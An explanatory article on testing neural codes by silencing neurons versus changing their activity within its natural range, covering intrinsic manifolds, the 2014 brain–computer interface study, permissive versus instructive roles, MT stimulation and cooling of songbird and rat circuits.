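# Testing neural codes by silencing neurons or by changing their activity within its natural range

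## What does it mean to test a neural code by changing activity?

A neural code is the set of features of neural activity that the rest of the brain uses to produce a percept or an action: which cells fire, how many spikes they fire, and when. Neuroscientists test a proposed code by changing the activity of neurons in a living animal and measuring how its behaviour changes. They can silence a group of neurons, stopping or nearly stopping their firing for a time, but this can put a circuit in a state that it never enters by itself. They can also weaken, drive or replay activity within its physiological range, meaning the rates, timings and joint patterns that the circuit shows when left alone. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar choice when they remove a unit's activation (the number it takes for a given input). They can replace it with zero or with a value that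 the unit takes on other inputs.

### From recording to intervention

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. The number of spikes a cell fires per second is its firing rate. Many cells fire faster for some stimuli or movements than for others, which neuroscientists call tuning. For example, a cell in the visual cortex might fire 40 spikes per second when a vertical edge appears and 5 when a horizontal one does. According to *Neural manifolds*, an essay in The Transmitter, even a flash of light evokes activity in many neighbouring cells, and one cell may respond to both the colour and the shape of an object. Experimenters therefore record many cells at once and analyse their joint pattern, called population activity.

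Recordings show which activity accompanies a behaviour. If a cell fires faster each time a mouse turns left, it may help cause the turn, receive a copy of a command from another area, or respond to the change in posture. The recording could look the same in all three cases.

Information that an experimenter can extract from a recording may also play no part in the behaviour. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural data, addresses this by measuring "intersection information", the part of the information in neural activity that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* gives an example from touch. A sensory system that can tell spike times apart to within 1 millisecond might use that precision only for very fine textures, because spike times at a resolution of tens of milliseconds are enough to distinguish coarse ones.

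An experimenter can turn a correlation into evidence of a cause by randomisation, which means setting one variable independently of all the others. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, point out that whether an experiment provides this evidence does not depend simply on whether it perturbs neural activity or only records it. In their first example, an experimenter plays sounds from random positions to a marmoset, records along its auditory pathway, and has the animal report where each sound came from. Because the sound's position is random, its effects on the neurons and on the behaviour are causal findings even without perturbing the brain, but the link between the neurons and the behaviour remains a correlation.

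In their contrasting second example, an experimenter randomises the spiking of the cells in a mouse's area A that project to area B. This shows that the cells influence both area B and the mouse's behaviour, but not that area B drives the behaviour, because the stimulation could have affected the behaviour by another route.

Perturbation experiments usually test either whether a region is necessary for a behaviour or whether activity is sufficient to cause it. Experimenters test necessity by inactivating the region to see if the behaviour fails, and sufficiency by using stimulation to produce the activity and see if the behaviour follows. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, describes a stimulation experiment in monkeys categorising sounds. Electrical stimulation in one auditory area, AL, biased the animals towards the choice that matched the frequency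 tuning of the stimulated site, while stimulation in a neighbouring area, ML, did not.

A brain area can be sufficient to drive a behaviour without being necessary for it, since other areas may also be able to drive it, and an area can be necessary without being sufficient. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* illustrates the risk of confusing necessity with sufficiency using the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need the dentate gyrus, and an experimenter who planned from those studies alone could have overlooked its ability to trigger retrieval. Such studies also show that an area is unnecessary only under the conditions tested.

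Neither property identifies a code. Silencing an area removes its firing rates, spike timing and correlations together, so if behaviour then fails, we cannot tell which of them mattered. Jazayeri and Afraz make a related point with an old riddle about a radio. If removing a transistor adds noise to the sound, it does not follow that the transistor's function was to suppress noise.

### State space and the intrinsic manifold

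Jazayeri and Afraz define the neural code as the minimum set of features that control the behaviour. *Time Is of the Essence* similarly defines a difference in activity as part of the code only if the rest of the nervous system uses it. Under both definitions, a feature that an experimenter can decode from a recording may not be part of the code.

Jazayeri and Afraz explain how one might search among the candidates by imagining a Martian who studies a clock with a tool that can move every atom in it. Moving atoms at random would teach the Martian very little. Turning a whole cogwheel, so that its atoms keep their relative positions, would show what the cogwheel does. The neural counterpart of a cogwheel is a group of neurons whose activity varies together, and an experimenter would change their activity while preserving the relations among their firing rates.

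These relations can be described geometrically in state space, which has one axis for each neuron. The activity of the whole group at one moment is a single point in that space. For example, suppose that while an animal performs a task, neuron 1 fires at 5 to 15 spikes per second and neuron 2 always fires twice as fast. The pair's states then form a straight line segment from (5, 10) to (15, 30). This segment is the intrinsic manifold, the part of state space that the circuit visits during natural activity in the task. With real, noisy neurons, the points would scatter in a band around the line.

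Suppose the pair is at (10, 20) and an experimenter pushes it to (14, 28). The pair also reaches this state by itself, so this is an on-manifold perturbation. If the experimenter raises only neuron 1, the pair lands at (14, 20), and the perturbation is off-manifold. Neuron 1 often fires at 14 spikes per second and neuron 2 often fires at 20, but never both at once, so checking each cell's rate separately would not reveal the mismatch. Silencing neuron 1 gives (0, 20), where neither neuron 1's rate nor the combination of rates occurs naturally in the circuit.

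As a population gains neurons, its natural states make up a smaller share of the possible ones. Humphries (2020) notes in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* that even weak correlations restrict a population to a small subset of the joint patterns that independent cells would produce. Changing activity in a random direction will therefore almost always move it off the manifold of natural states.

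### The parts of the physiological range

"Physiological" covers at least five separate properties: the firing rate of each cell, the number of cells active at once, their synchrony (how closely their spikes coincide), the timing of spikes and of changes in rate, and the correlations between cells (which ones tend to be active together). A stimulus can match natural activity in one of these properties but not in the others.

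In a group of 20 cells, about four might be active at any moment, each firing about 10 irregularly spaced spikes per second. An experimenter then makes all 20 fire with a flash of light every 100 milliseconds. Each cell now fires at the natural rate of an active cell, but five times too many cells are active, they all fire within a few milliseconds of one another, their spikes are evenly spaced, and cells that never normally fire together now do. Stimulating only four cells would correct the number, and choosing four that normally fire together would correct the correlations. Giving each cell separate, irregularly timed flashes would make their synchrony and timing more natural.

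Real experiments also mix natural and unnatural properties, sometimes usefully. Jazayeri and Afraz discuss the work of Long and Fee on songbirds, whose song depends on a precise sequence of bursts in a brain nucleus called HVC. Long and Fee cooled HVC, which slowed the sequence to an unnatural speed but left the activity at any one instant natural. The birds sang more slowly, but the song otherwise kept its structure, which is good evidence that HVC sets the tempo.

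Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex is a cruder case. People report an unfamiliar spot of light, which suggests that the stimulation produces a pattern of activity that ordinary vision does not. Strong stimulation still triggers a reflexive orienting response, so that response cannot depend on every detail of the natural pattern. Similarly, if setting only the average firing rate over a trial gives selective control of a behaviour, the experimenter may not need finer timing to explain that behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz work through the other pairings of perturbation and outcome in the same way.

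A familiar state can occur at the wrong moment, so time needs separate treatment. If activity usually passes through ten states in order, a jump from the third to the tenth reaches a familiar state through a transition the circuit never normally makes. Jazayeri and Afraz address this by adding time as an axis, so that each moment has its own manifold. Researchers usually estimate a manifold from correlations, which discard some of the order of events. For much the same reason, *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* proposes distinguishing "on-dynamics" from "off-dynamics" perturbations.

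### The 2014 brain–computer interface experiment

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether the manifold reflects a constraint in the circuit or is only a way to visualize data. They recorded 85 to 91 units (a unit is the spikes picked up by one electrode) in the primary motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. A brain–computer interface turned this activity into the velocity of a cursor, which the monkeys steered to targets on a screen. The experimenters knew the exact rule that linked activity to cursor movement, and they could change it.

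Each day they estimated a flat, ten-dimensional manifold using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds patterns of variation shared among many signals. They also fitted an "intuitive" mapping that the monkey could use straight away. After a few hundred trials, they changed the mapping in one of two ways. A within-manifold change shuffled the effects of the ten shared patterns on the cursor, so the monkey could regain control by using familiar patterns in new ways. An outside-manifold change shuffled the individual units, so regaining control required combinations of activity that the circuit had not been producing.

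The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. They regained good control after within-manifold changes (42 sessions) but mostly stayed impaired after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). The two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar shifts in the tuning of single units, so general difficulty does not explain the difference. The monkeys did learn a few outside-manifold mappings. Sadtler and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the manifold because the task was simple.

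In this experiment, "perturbation" means changing the mapping, not stimulating or silencing neurons. The experiment tested which activity patterns motor cortex can learn to produce within hours. It did not test which patterns the rest of the brain reads, because the experimenters supplied the readout. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2019) suggests one possible reason for this limit on learning. In a simulated network, reorienting activity within the manifold required only minor changes to the connections, while moving it outside the manifold required rewiring the network.

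### What counts as the manifold

An estimated manifold depends on the recording and how it is analyzed. Sadtler and colleagues' estimates of its dimension ranged from 4 to 16 across days, and they note that the figure could change with the richness of the task, the number of neurons, the amount of data and the method of analysis. Activity can also look low-dimensional just because it is brief. A reach lasts about a second, and activity in the cortex stays correlated with itself for about a tenth of that, so each reach provides roughly ten independent samples. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, took this into account and found that networks with random connections match the low dimension measured in monkey motor cortex.

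Estimates of a neural manifold's dimension rise under richer experimental conditions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of simple, instructed tasks tend to find about ten dimensions or fewer, while its own analysis of mouse responses to thousands of natural images supports a high-dimensional manifold. "Off-manifold" therefore means "not seen in these cells, during this task, with this analysis". A longer recording or a second task could show that the same state occurs naturally.

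Researchers also disagree about what "manifold" means. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. Real neural data often don't fit this definition because they are noisy and sparsely sampled, as Chung and Abbott (2021) acknowledge in *Neural population geometry*. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, thinks neuroscientists can safely ignore this objection. The Transmitter's essay reserves the term for smooth, continuous surfaces with fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz use it for the states observed in the task, whether or not they form such a surface. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, use it for the states that the circuit's constraints allow.

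The choice of definition can change whether a manipulation counts as off-manifold. Silencing both neurons in the example above gives (0, 0), which lies on the same straight line as the natural states, so a flat manifold of the kind that Sadtler and colleagues fitted would include it. But the pair never naturally fires below (5, 10), so (0, 0) is off-manifold by Jazayeri and Afraz's definition.

The disagreement over the word reflects a disagreement about the brain. Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that reducing the activity of many neurons to a few dimensions is a convenient tool, from a strong one, that the brain computes with those dimensions. Humphries counts the 2014 experiment as evidence for the strong principle, but lists the great variety of cell types among the facts that the principle does not easily explain. Perturbation experiments can proceed without resolving this disagreement,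 since they require only the weaker observation that a circuit enters some joint states and not others.

### On-manifold for some cells, off-manifold for the rest

No perturbation of part of a brain can be natural for the whole brain. Suppose the example had a third neuron that always fired three times as fast as neuron 1, so that (10, 20, 30) was a natural state. If an experimenter drove neurons 1 and 2 to (14, 28), the pair would be on-manifold, and neuron 3 would normally fire at 42. But unless the connections among the cells raised it to 42, neuron 3 would stay near 30, and (14, 28, 30) is a state that never occurs naturally.

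Jazayeri and Afraz think this break is what makes the experiment powerful. Randomising the activity of some cells removes the influence of its usual causes but preserves its effects. If the activity of every other neuron in the brain changed too, the result would be indistinguishable from natural variation, and nobody could tell which cells had mattered. Experimenters therefore have to choose which correlations to preserve and which to break. Jazayeri and Afraz advise trying a smaller group of cells if an on-manifold change to the group controls the behaviour, and trying other cells or adding more if it has no effect.

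## What can silencing show about a code, and what does it leave open?

Silencing a group of neurons deprives the cells downstream of both a signal and a steady drive. The signal is the part of the group's firing that varies from trial to trial with the stimulus or the choice. The steady drive is a roughly constant input that keeps the downstream cells close to firing. Behaviour can fail when either is lost, and the failure may look the same in both cases.

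### Signal and steady drive

Suppose a downstream cell fires only when its total input exceeds 60 spikes per second. Area A sends it 30 whatever the stimulus. Area C sends it 20 when a pattern moves left and 40 when it moves right. The totals are 50 and 70, so the cell fires only for rightward motion, and the animal can use that firing to judge direction. If an experimenter silences A, the totals fall to 20 and 40 and the cell never fires. The animal can no longer tell left from right, although A carried no information about direction.

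Now suppose the two areas swap inputs, so that A sends 20 or 40 depending on the direction and C sends a constant 30. Silencing A leaves a total of 30 on every trial, and again the cell never fires. The deficit is the same as before, even though A now carries the signal. Holding A at a constant 30 would distinguish the two cases. Behaviour would stay normal in the first case, but in the second the total would be 60 for both directions and the animal would fail.

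Newsome, Britten and colleagues faced this ambiguity in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990), when they studied the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Their monkeys watched a display in which some dots moved together and the rest moved at random, then reported the direction of the shared motion by looking at one of two lights. The threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkey to answer correctly on 82% of trials.

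A small injection of a toxin destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex in MT. The next day, thresholds were three to eight times higher in the half of the visual field that the damaged side serves, but unchanged in the other half. The monkey could also judge the orientation of a stationary grating as well as before. These controls rule out poor motivation and a general loss of sight as explanations. But Newsome and colleagues acknowledged that MT might supply only a "tonic, nonspecific drive" to another area that holds the directional signals. The controls cannot exclude this, because the other area might deal only with motion.

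### Transient inactivation against permanent lesions

If an area supplies only steady drive, the cells downstream might adjust to its loss. A permanent lesion would then do less harm in the long run than a brief inactivation does while it lasts. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues found this pattern in rats and songbirds (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015).

The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. The same laboratory had already shown that rats keep this skill after large lesions of motor cortex. In five trained rats, the experimenters injected the drug muscimol, which silences neurons for hours, into a volume of motor cortex they estimated to be much smaller than those lesions. The rats' timing and paw movements deteriorated badly. The experimenters later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days later, with no practice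 in between, it performed as it had before the lesion. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began after Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex during an injection.

Abrupt stimulation was just as misleading. In five other rats, activating motor cortex with light pulses of 50 milliseconds or one second disrupted the lever presses, although neither pulse length produced visible movement when the animals were resting.

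In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a nucleus called Nif disrupted song more than destroying it did. Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, the nucleus that sets the tempo of song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were close to the originals. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of juveniles. The same dose placed 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

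The experimenters then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. In four of eleven birds, the lesion removed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply in these four and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the songs were back to normal. The pattern of HVC activity during song also recovered, and by the third day it differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in recordings.

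A simulation of HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons reproduced the pattern of disruption and recovery. Without input from Nif, many cells stayed below their firing threshold, and activity moved down the chain more slowly or stopped early. When each simulated cell could adjust its excitability to restore its usual firing, the chain recovered. The real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs before they recovered. Otchy and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms, and in the rats nobody has yet identified the circuit that would have to adjust.

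They call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but takes no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour uses. The lack of practice is central to their argument because a brain would have needed practice to relearn the skill with other circuits. Neither the rat nor the birds with lesions on both sides had any before their first test.

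When an animal does get practice, recovery is ambiguous, since another area may have taken over an instructive role. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, separated these possibilities in three stages, using light to suppress the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice that had learned to detect faint patterns:

1. They suppressed V1 on a third of trials, and the mice detected the patterns much less well on those trials.
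2. They suppressed V1 throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
3. They went back to suppressing V1 on a third of trials, and the deficit returned.

If V1 had supplied only steady drive, and the downstream cells had adjusted to losing it, the third stage should have done little harm. The harm can't be explained by the adjustment wearing off between sessions, when V1 worked normally, because the mice did not start each session of the second stage badly. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, and that mice use it by default but can switch to other circuits. Their continuous light reduced V1's firing by about 76%, so the remaining activity may have helped the mice in the second stage. But it cannot fully explain their recovery, because seven mice with V1 lesions also recovered substantially, though not completely.

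### A table of outcomes

We can know that an area carries a signal without knowing which features of its activity make up the code. Jazayeri and Afraz address this with a scheme that considers both whether the change kept neural activity on the intrinsic manifold and what happened to behaviour. Behaviour also has a natural range, which consists of the choices, speeds and reaction times that an animal shows when nobody perturbs its brain.

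A change in behaviour is selective if it matches the activity the experimenter imposed. For instance, driving cells that prefer upward motion should produce more "up" choices. A general loss of accuracy or speed is non-selective.

| Effect on behaviour | After an on-manifold change | After an off-manifold change |
|---|---|---|
| Selective change | The group contains a neural code, perhaps along with cells that do not matter | The group contains a neural code, and the features that the change distorted were not needed |
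| Non-selective change | Control probably requires other or additional neurons | The group may matter, or the unnatural activity may have disturbed other pathways |
| No change | The group's activity may be a by-product, or control requires other or additional neurons | Very little |
| Behaviour never seen naturally | The group's natural state may have clashed with the state of the rest of the brain | The unnatural activity may have engaged pathways that the behaviour does not normally use |

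Jazayeri and Afraz say little about the second and fourth outcomes of on-manifold changes. The entry for the second follows from their general advice to look for more neurons when control fails. The entry for the fourth is an inference from the fact that every partial perturbation breaks correlations.

Silencing usually pushes activity outside its natural range (off-manifold), because few circuits fall completely silent during a task. This matters most when silencing does not change behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz rank an off-manifold null result among the least informative, because it has at least three explanations. The area may be irrelevant, the experimenter may have changed too few neurons, or the experimenter may have changed the right neurons without altering the activity that carries the code. Testing whether a variable influences behaviour assumes that the experiment puts the variable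 into states it can normally take. If it does not, a null result is weak evidence about the variable's normal role.

The same doubt applies to double dissociations, which neuroscientists usually treat as strong evidence. Suppose activating cell type X changes behaviour A but not B, and activating cell type Y changes B but not A. X may still serve B through a firing pattern that the stimulation did not imitate, so the result does not show that X serves only A.

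A null result from stimulating the human brain can be misleading. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews two studies of regions that respond selectively to faces. In one, stimulation over such a region produced either no sensation or a simple spot of light, which might suggest that the region has no role in seeing faces. In the other, stimulation at two-thirds of face-selective sites either made patients hallucinate faces or stopped them from naming familiar ones. Differences in the patients, the electrodes' positions and the stimulation patterns may all have contributed to the different results.

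Redundancy can also hide an area's role. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and reversible inactivation, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one impairs these movements only for a time, while destroying both causes a lasting impairment. An experimenter who lesioned one structure and tested after the movements had recovered could wrongly conclude that it plays no part in them.

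### Stimulating a column in MT

The lesion in MT did not show whether the area supplies a directional signal or only steady drive. Salzman, Newsome and their colleagues settled the question by stimulating MT while monkeys judged the moving dots. Neighbouring cells in MT form columns that share a preferred direction, so a weak current from one electrode mostly activates cells tuned to the same direction. On half the trials, the experimenters passed 200 pulses per second through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible.

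Newsome and colleagues tested stimulation at 62 sites in three monkeys. It significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it pushed them towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. In two example experiments, the effect matched that of adding 7.7% and 20.1% more dots moving in that direction. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferences, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Extra activity that carried no information about direction could have changed the monkeys' accuracy, but it could not have produced biases that followed each site's preference.

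Regular pulses that excite many cells together do not reproduce natural firing, so the stimulation was off-manifold, yet its effect was selective. Jazayeri and Afraz explain why such a crude method worked. The cells in a column have similar tuning, so their joint activity varies mostly along one dimension, and exciting the whole column shifts that activity roughly along the same dimension. The result also suggests that the natural spacing and synchrony of spikes were not needed to bias this choice, though they may matter for finer judgements. The 32 sites without a significant effect do not show that the cells there were irrelevant, because the stimulation was off-manifold.

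Stronger currents make the effect less selective. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes the effects of stimulating MT and a neighbouring motion area. At 10 to 20 microamperes, the current biases choices in a particular direction and often makes the animal somewhat less accurate. At about 80 microamperes or more, the general loss of accuracy dominates. Using only the stronger current would therefore reveal much less about what the cells encode.

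### A whole area against one of its projections

Choosing cells by their connections can also make an effect selective. Znamenskiy and Zador (2013), in *Corticostriatal neurons in auditory cortex drive decisions during auditory discrimination*, trained rats to choose between two responses according to the frequency of a sound. They used light to control only the auditory cortex neurons that project to the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. Activating these neurons biased the rats towards the choice that matched the neurons' preferred frequency, and inactivating them biased the rats the other way. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that perturbing auditory cortex without targeting this projection only made the rats less sensitive to the difference between sounds. They attribute the contrast to secondary effects, which the targeted method avoided.

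The inactivation result shows that removing activity can have a selective effect. Losing a drive that supports both choices equally could lower accuracy, but it would not bias choices in a direction that depends on the tuning of the inactivated cells. The rest of auditory cortex presumably kept responding to the sound, which left the area in a combination of states it would not normally enter. The shift in choices was still predictable, so this bias does not depend on preserving every natural correlation between the projecting cells and their neighbours.

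In *Stable representation of sounds in the posterior striatum during flexible auditory decisions*, Guo, Walker and colleagues (2018) found a similar contrast in mice, one step further along the pathway. Activating neurons in the posterior striatum during a sound biased the animals' choices, while inactivating them largely impaired discrimination. The activation caused no systematic movement, so it probably biased choices by changing the sound information rather than by directly driving movement.

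### Single cones and colours without names

Light on the retina can also produce an off-manifold state. Human colour vision depends on L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths respectively. The eye's optics normally blur even the smallest spot of light over a dozen or more cones. Neighbouring cones therefore receive similar amounts of light, and one cone almost never responds strongly while those around it stay quiet.

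Hofer, Singer and Williams (2005), in *Different sensations from cones with the same photopigment*, produced this unusual state by correcting the blur with adaptive optics. They showed five people flashes less than half as wide as a cone. They had mapped each person's cones but did not aim at particular ones, so small eye movements determined where each flash landed.

All five participants needed white and at least five other colour names to describe flashes of a single wavelength, 550 nanometres. They all sometimes reported blue or purple at wavelengths to which S cones barely respond. Two needed an extra category, "indescribable", for flashes they saw but could not match to any definable sensation, and one of them used it for about half of the flashes. Jazayeri and Afraz make the slightly stronger claim that people had never experienced some of the colours before.

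The experiment was informative because researchers already understood colour vision under ordinary conditions. It showed that cones of the same class can produce different sensations, which a simple model with one colour per cone class would not predict. Jazayeri and Afraz warn that scientists who had started with single cones might have missed the principle that colour vision depends on three cone classes. Hofer and colleagues describe a similar mistake from 1954, when Hartridge used tiny flashes, found more than three colour sensations and wrongly concluded that the retina must have more than three kinds of receptor.

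### What silencing can establish

Silencing remains the test of whether a behaviour needs a brain area. Newsome and colleagues destroyed all of MT on one side of one monkey's brain, and the monkey's motion thresholds never fully recovered. The stimulation experiments alone could not have shown that the rest of the brain was unable to fully replace MT.

Silencing with light can also show when a behaviour needs an area. Unlike a lesion, it lets an experimenter suppress activity for a fraction of a second, while a stimulus is present or during the delay before a response, and compare those trials with trials without silencing from the same session.

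The size of a deficit is a less reliable guide to an area's importance. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that silencing that spreads beyond an area's border can exaggerate the area's importance, while silencing only part of it can leave enough tissue for the animal to perform the task. Rebound firing when the silencing ends, heating from the light used to silence neurons and compensation by the other hemisphere can also distort the result. Partial suppression avoids some of these problems and keeps the area's activity closer to its natural range.

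## What do graded and partial inactivation add?

Graded inactivation lowers a circuit's activity by a chosen amount, or in a chosen fraction of its cells, without abolishing it. Experimenters can repeat it at several strengths and plot behaviour against the amount of activity removed, which gives a dose–response curve. Two hypotheses about a neural code may predict the same failure when the circuit is silent but different behaviour when it is only partly inactivated.

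### Two pools of neurons

Suppose an animal judges whether a pattern moves left or right. One pool of neurons responds most to leftward motion and another responds most to rightward motion. When the pattern moves left, the pools fire at 30 and 20 spikes per second, respectively. The animal might base its choice on the ratio of these rates, 1.5, or on their difference, 10 spikes per second.

An experimenter now suppresses both pools by 20%, to 24 and 16. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference has fallen to 8. If the comparison always adds the same amount of noise, an animal that uses the difference will make more errors, while one that uses the ratio will do as well as before. Silencing both pools leaves nothing to compare, so either animal has to guess.

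Suppose the noise is large enough that both animals start at 84% correct. For the difference, this means a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second. At 20%, 40% and 80% suppression, the animal that uses the difference falls to 79%, 73% and 58% correct. The other animal stays at 84% until the pools fall silent.

This test depends on where the noise arises. If it comes only from irregular firing in the pools themselves, the two animals will always make the same choice, because the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the difference exceeds 0, and losing spikes would impair both animals' choices. The suppression must also lower both pools by the same proportion. Lowering only the first pool's firing by 20% gives 24 and 20, which reduces both the ratio and the difference.

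### Ways to weaken activity

Many methods use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that make a neuron fire or fall silent when lit. Experimenters can shine weak light on cells that carry an inhibitory opsin, or use light to excite inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. Chemogenetic methods give neurons an engineered receptor so a particular drug reduces their firing. Each method preserves a different part of neurons' natural range of activity.

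| Method | What can stay natural | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak light on an inhibitory opsin | Average firing rates, and spike timing that still follows the cells' inputs | Evenness: some cells may fall silent while others barely change |
| Weak light that excites inhibitory neurons | Average rates of the excitatory cells | Rates of the inhibitory neurons, and their usual relation to the excitatory ones |
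| Low dose of a drug | Relative rates and timing, if all cells lose a similar share of their spikes | Activity throughout the session, because the drug acts too slowly to target one moment |
| Mild cooling | The order of events and much of the joint pattern | The speed of the sequence, and often firing rates |
| Inhibiting a fraction of the cells | Rates and timing in many of the remaining cells | The number of active cells, and correlations between the inhibited cells and the rest |

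### Slowing a circuit by cooling it

Silencing is a poor test of what sets a behaviour's tempo, because tempo can't be measured if the behaviour stops. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) avoided this problem by using a small thermoelectric device to cool the song nucleus HVC on both sides of the brain in ten zebra finches. The birds' song motif, a sequence of sounds lasting half a second to a second, became 17% to 45% longer. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, it lengthened by an average of about 2.8% per degree. The sounds themselves changed only slightly.

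Cooling stretched the song at every timescale. Details within syllables lengthened by about 2.9% per degree, the intervals between the starts of syllables by 3.1%, and the intervals between the starts of motifs by 3.2%. If a clock outside HVC had started each syllable or motif, those intervals should have changed little.

Long and Fee also cooled RA, the motor nucleus that HVC drives, in four birds. The song slowed a little, but the slight cooling that reached HVC fully explained the slowing. Cooling clearly affected RA itself. In anaesthetised birds, cooling RA by 10 °C reduced its neurons' steady firing 2.5-fold, while the bursts that HVC triggers in RA continued. The rate of RA's steady firing is therefore unlikely to be part of the code for song timing.

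Cooling HVC on only one side slowed the song by an intermediate amount. Some parts of the song stretched only when the left side was cooled, and others only when the right side was. Control of the tempo may therefore switch between the two sides during a song.

Whether cooling stays within the physiological range depends on how much it changes the brain's temperature. A finch's song normally varies in duration by only about 1% from one rendition to the next, so a 45% stretch is far outside the normal range. But Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male's brain warms when he sees a female, and that this largely explains why he sings faster to her. Small experimental changes in temperature therefore imitate natural ones.

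Stronger cooling can split syllables as well as stretch them. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes cooling HVC in seven male canaries. Their syllables stretched until HVC was about 5 °C colder. With further cooling, many complex syllables split into shorter ones. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* argues that a clock in HVC that only sends commands downstream cannot explain this splitting. In its simulation, HVC is part of a loop, and cooling both slows HVC and delays the input that returns to it. Long and Fee's results are compatible with some feedback of this kind, because they show that HVC helps set the tempo but not that it contains the whole clock.

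In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Monteiro and colleagues applied the same method to the striatum in rats. The animals heard two tones and reported whether the interval between them was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *The Timekeeper Within* (2023), rats with a cooled striatum were more likely to answer "short", and rats with a warmed one "long". The abstract of a talk on this work at ENS in Paris describes the misjudgements as graded.

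This is what we would expect if rats judge time by how far striatal activity has moved through a regular sequence. If cooling stretches the sequence by 10%, the activity will take 1.65 seconds to reach the state it usually reaches at 1.5 seconds, so the rat will judge an interval of 1.6 seconds to be short. The rats' movements did not slow down or speed up in the same way, which suggests that the sequence guides the choice but does not continuously control movement.

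In an earlier experiment, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, injected the silencing drug muscimol into the striatum and found that rats became less sensitive to duration. They also found that striatal activity naturally ran faster when rats judged an interval to be longer. The silencing showed that the judgement needs the striatum, but the striatum could have been needed only to supply steady drive. Changing the speed of its activity with temperature added evidence for a timing signal, because it shifted the judgements in a predictable direction.

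Silencing can sometimes reveal something about timing too. Neuroscience News describes an experiment in which silencing the motor cortex paused the timer for a movement, while silencing the striatum reset it.

Cooling can change more than the speed of neural activity. According to *Mild Focal Cooling Decouples Dendrites to Reconfigure Cortical Output*, a local temperature difference of about 4 °C changed how strongly cortical neurons responded to their inputs. The cooling made the animals' sense of touch less precise but left their rhythmic movements intact. Experimenters therefore need to check that cooling preserves the pattern of activity. Monteiro and colleagues checked this in anaesthetised rats by using light to set off waves of striatal activity. Cooling stretched the waves and warming compressed them without disrupting their pattern. They kept the cooling mild because a larger drop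 would have shut the activity down.

### Weak suppression in monkey visual cortex

A small effect on behaviour is hard to interpret because the suppressed cells may play a small role, other cells may carry the same information, or the brain may have adapted to the loss. Changing the dose can help separate these explanations. If the role is small, the effect should stay small even when the experimenter suppresses all the cells involved. If other cells carry the same information, the effect should grow as the suppression reaches them. If the brain adapts, the effect should be largest at first and then fade.

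In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) trained two monkeys to report whether a briefly shown face was male or female. On half the trials, they lit a region about 1 millimetre across in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area where some neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. The light removed a median of 33% of the spikes an image evoked.

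Suppression at 17 sites rich in face neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, but did not change it significantly for faces on the same side. Equally strong suppression at 23 other sites had no detectable effect, so the deficit did not come from a general disturbance of the cortex.

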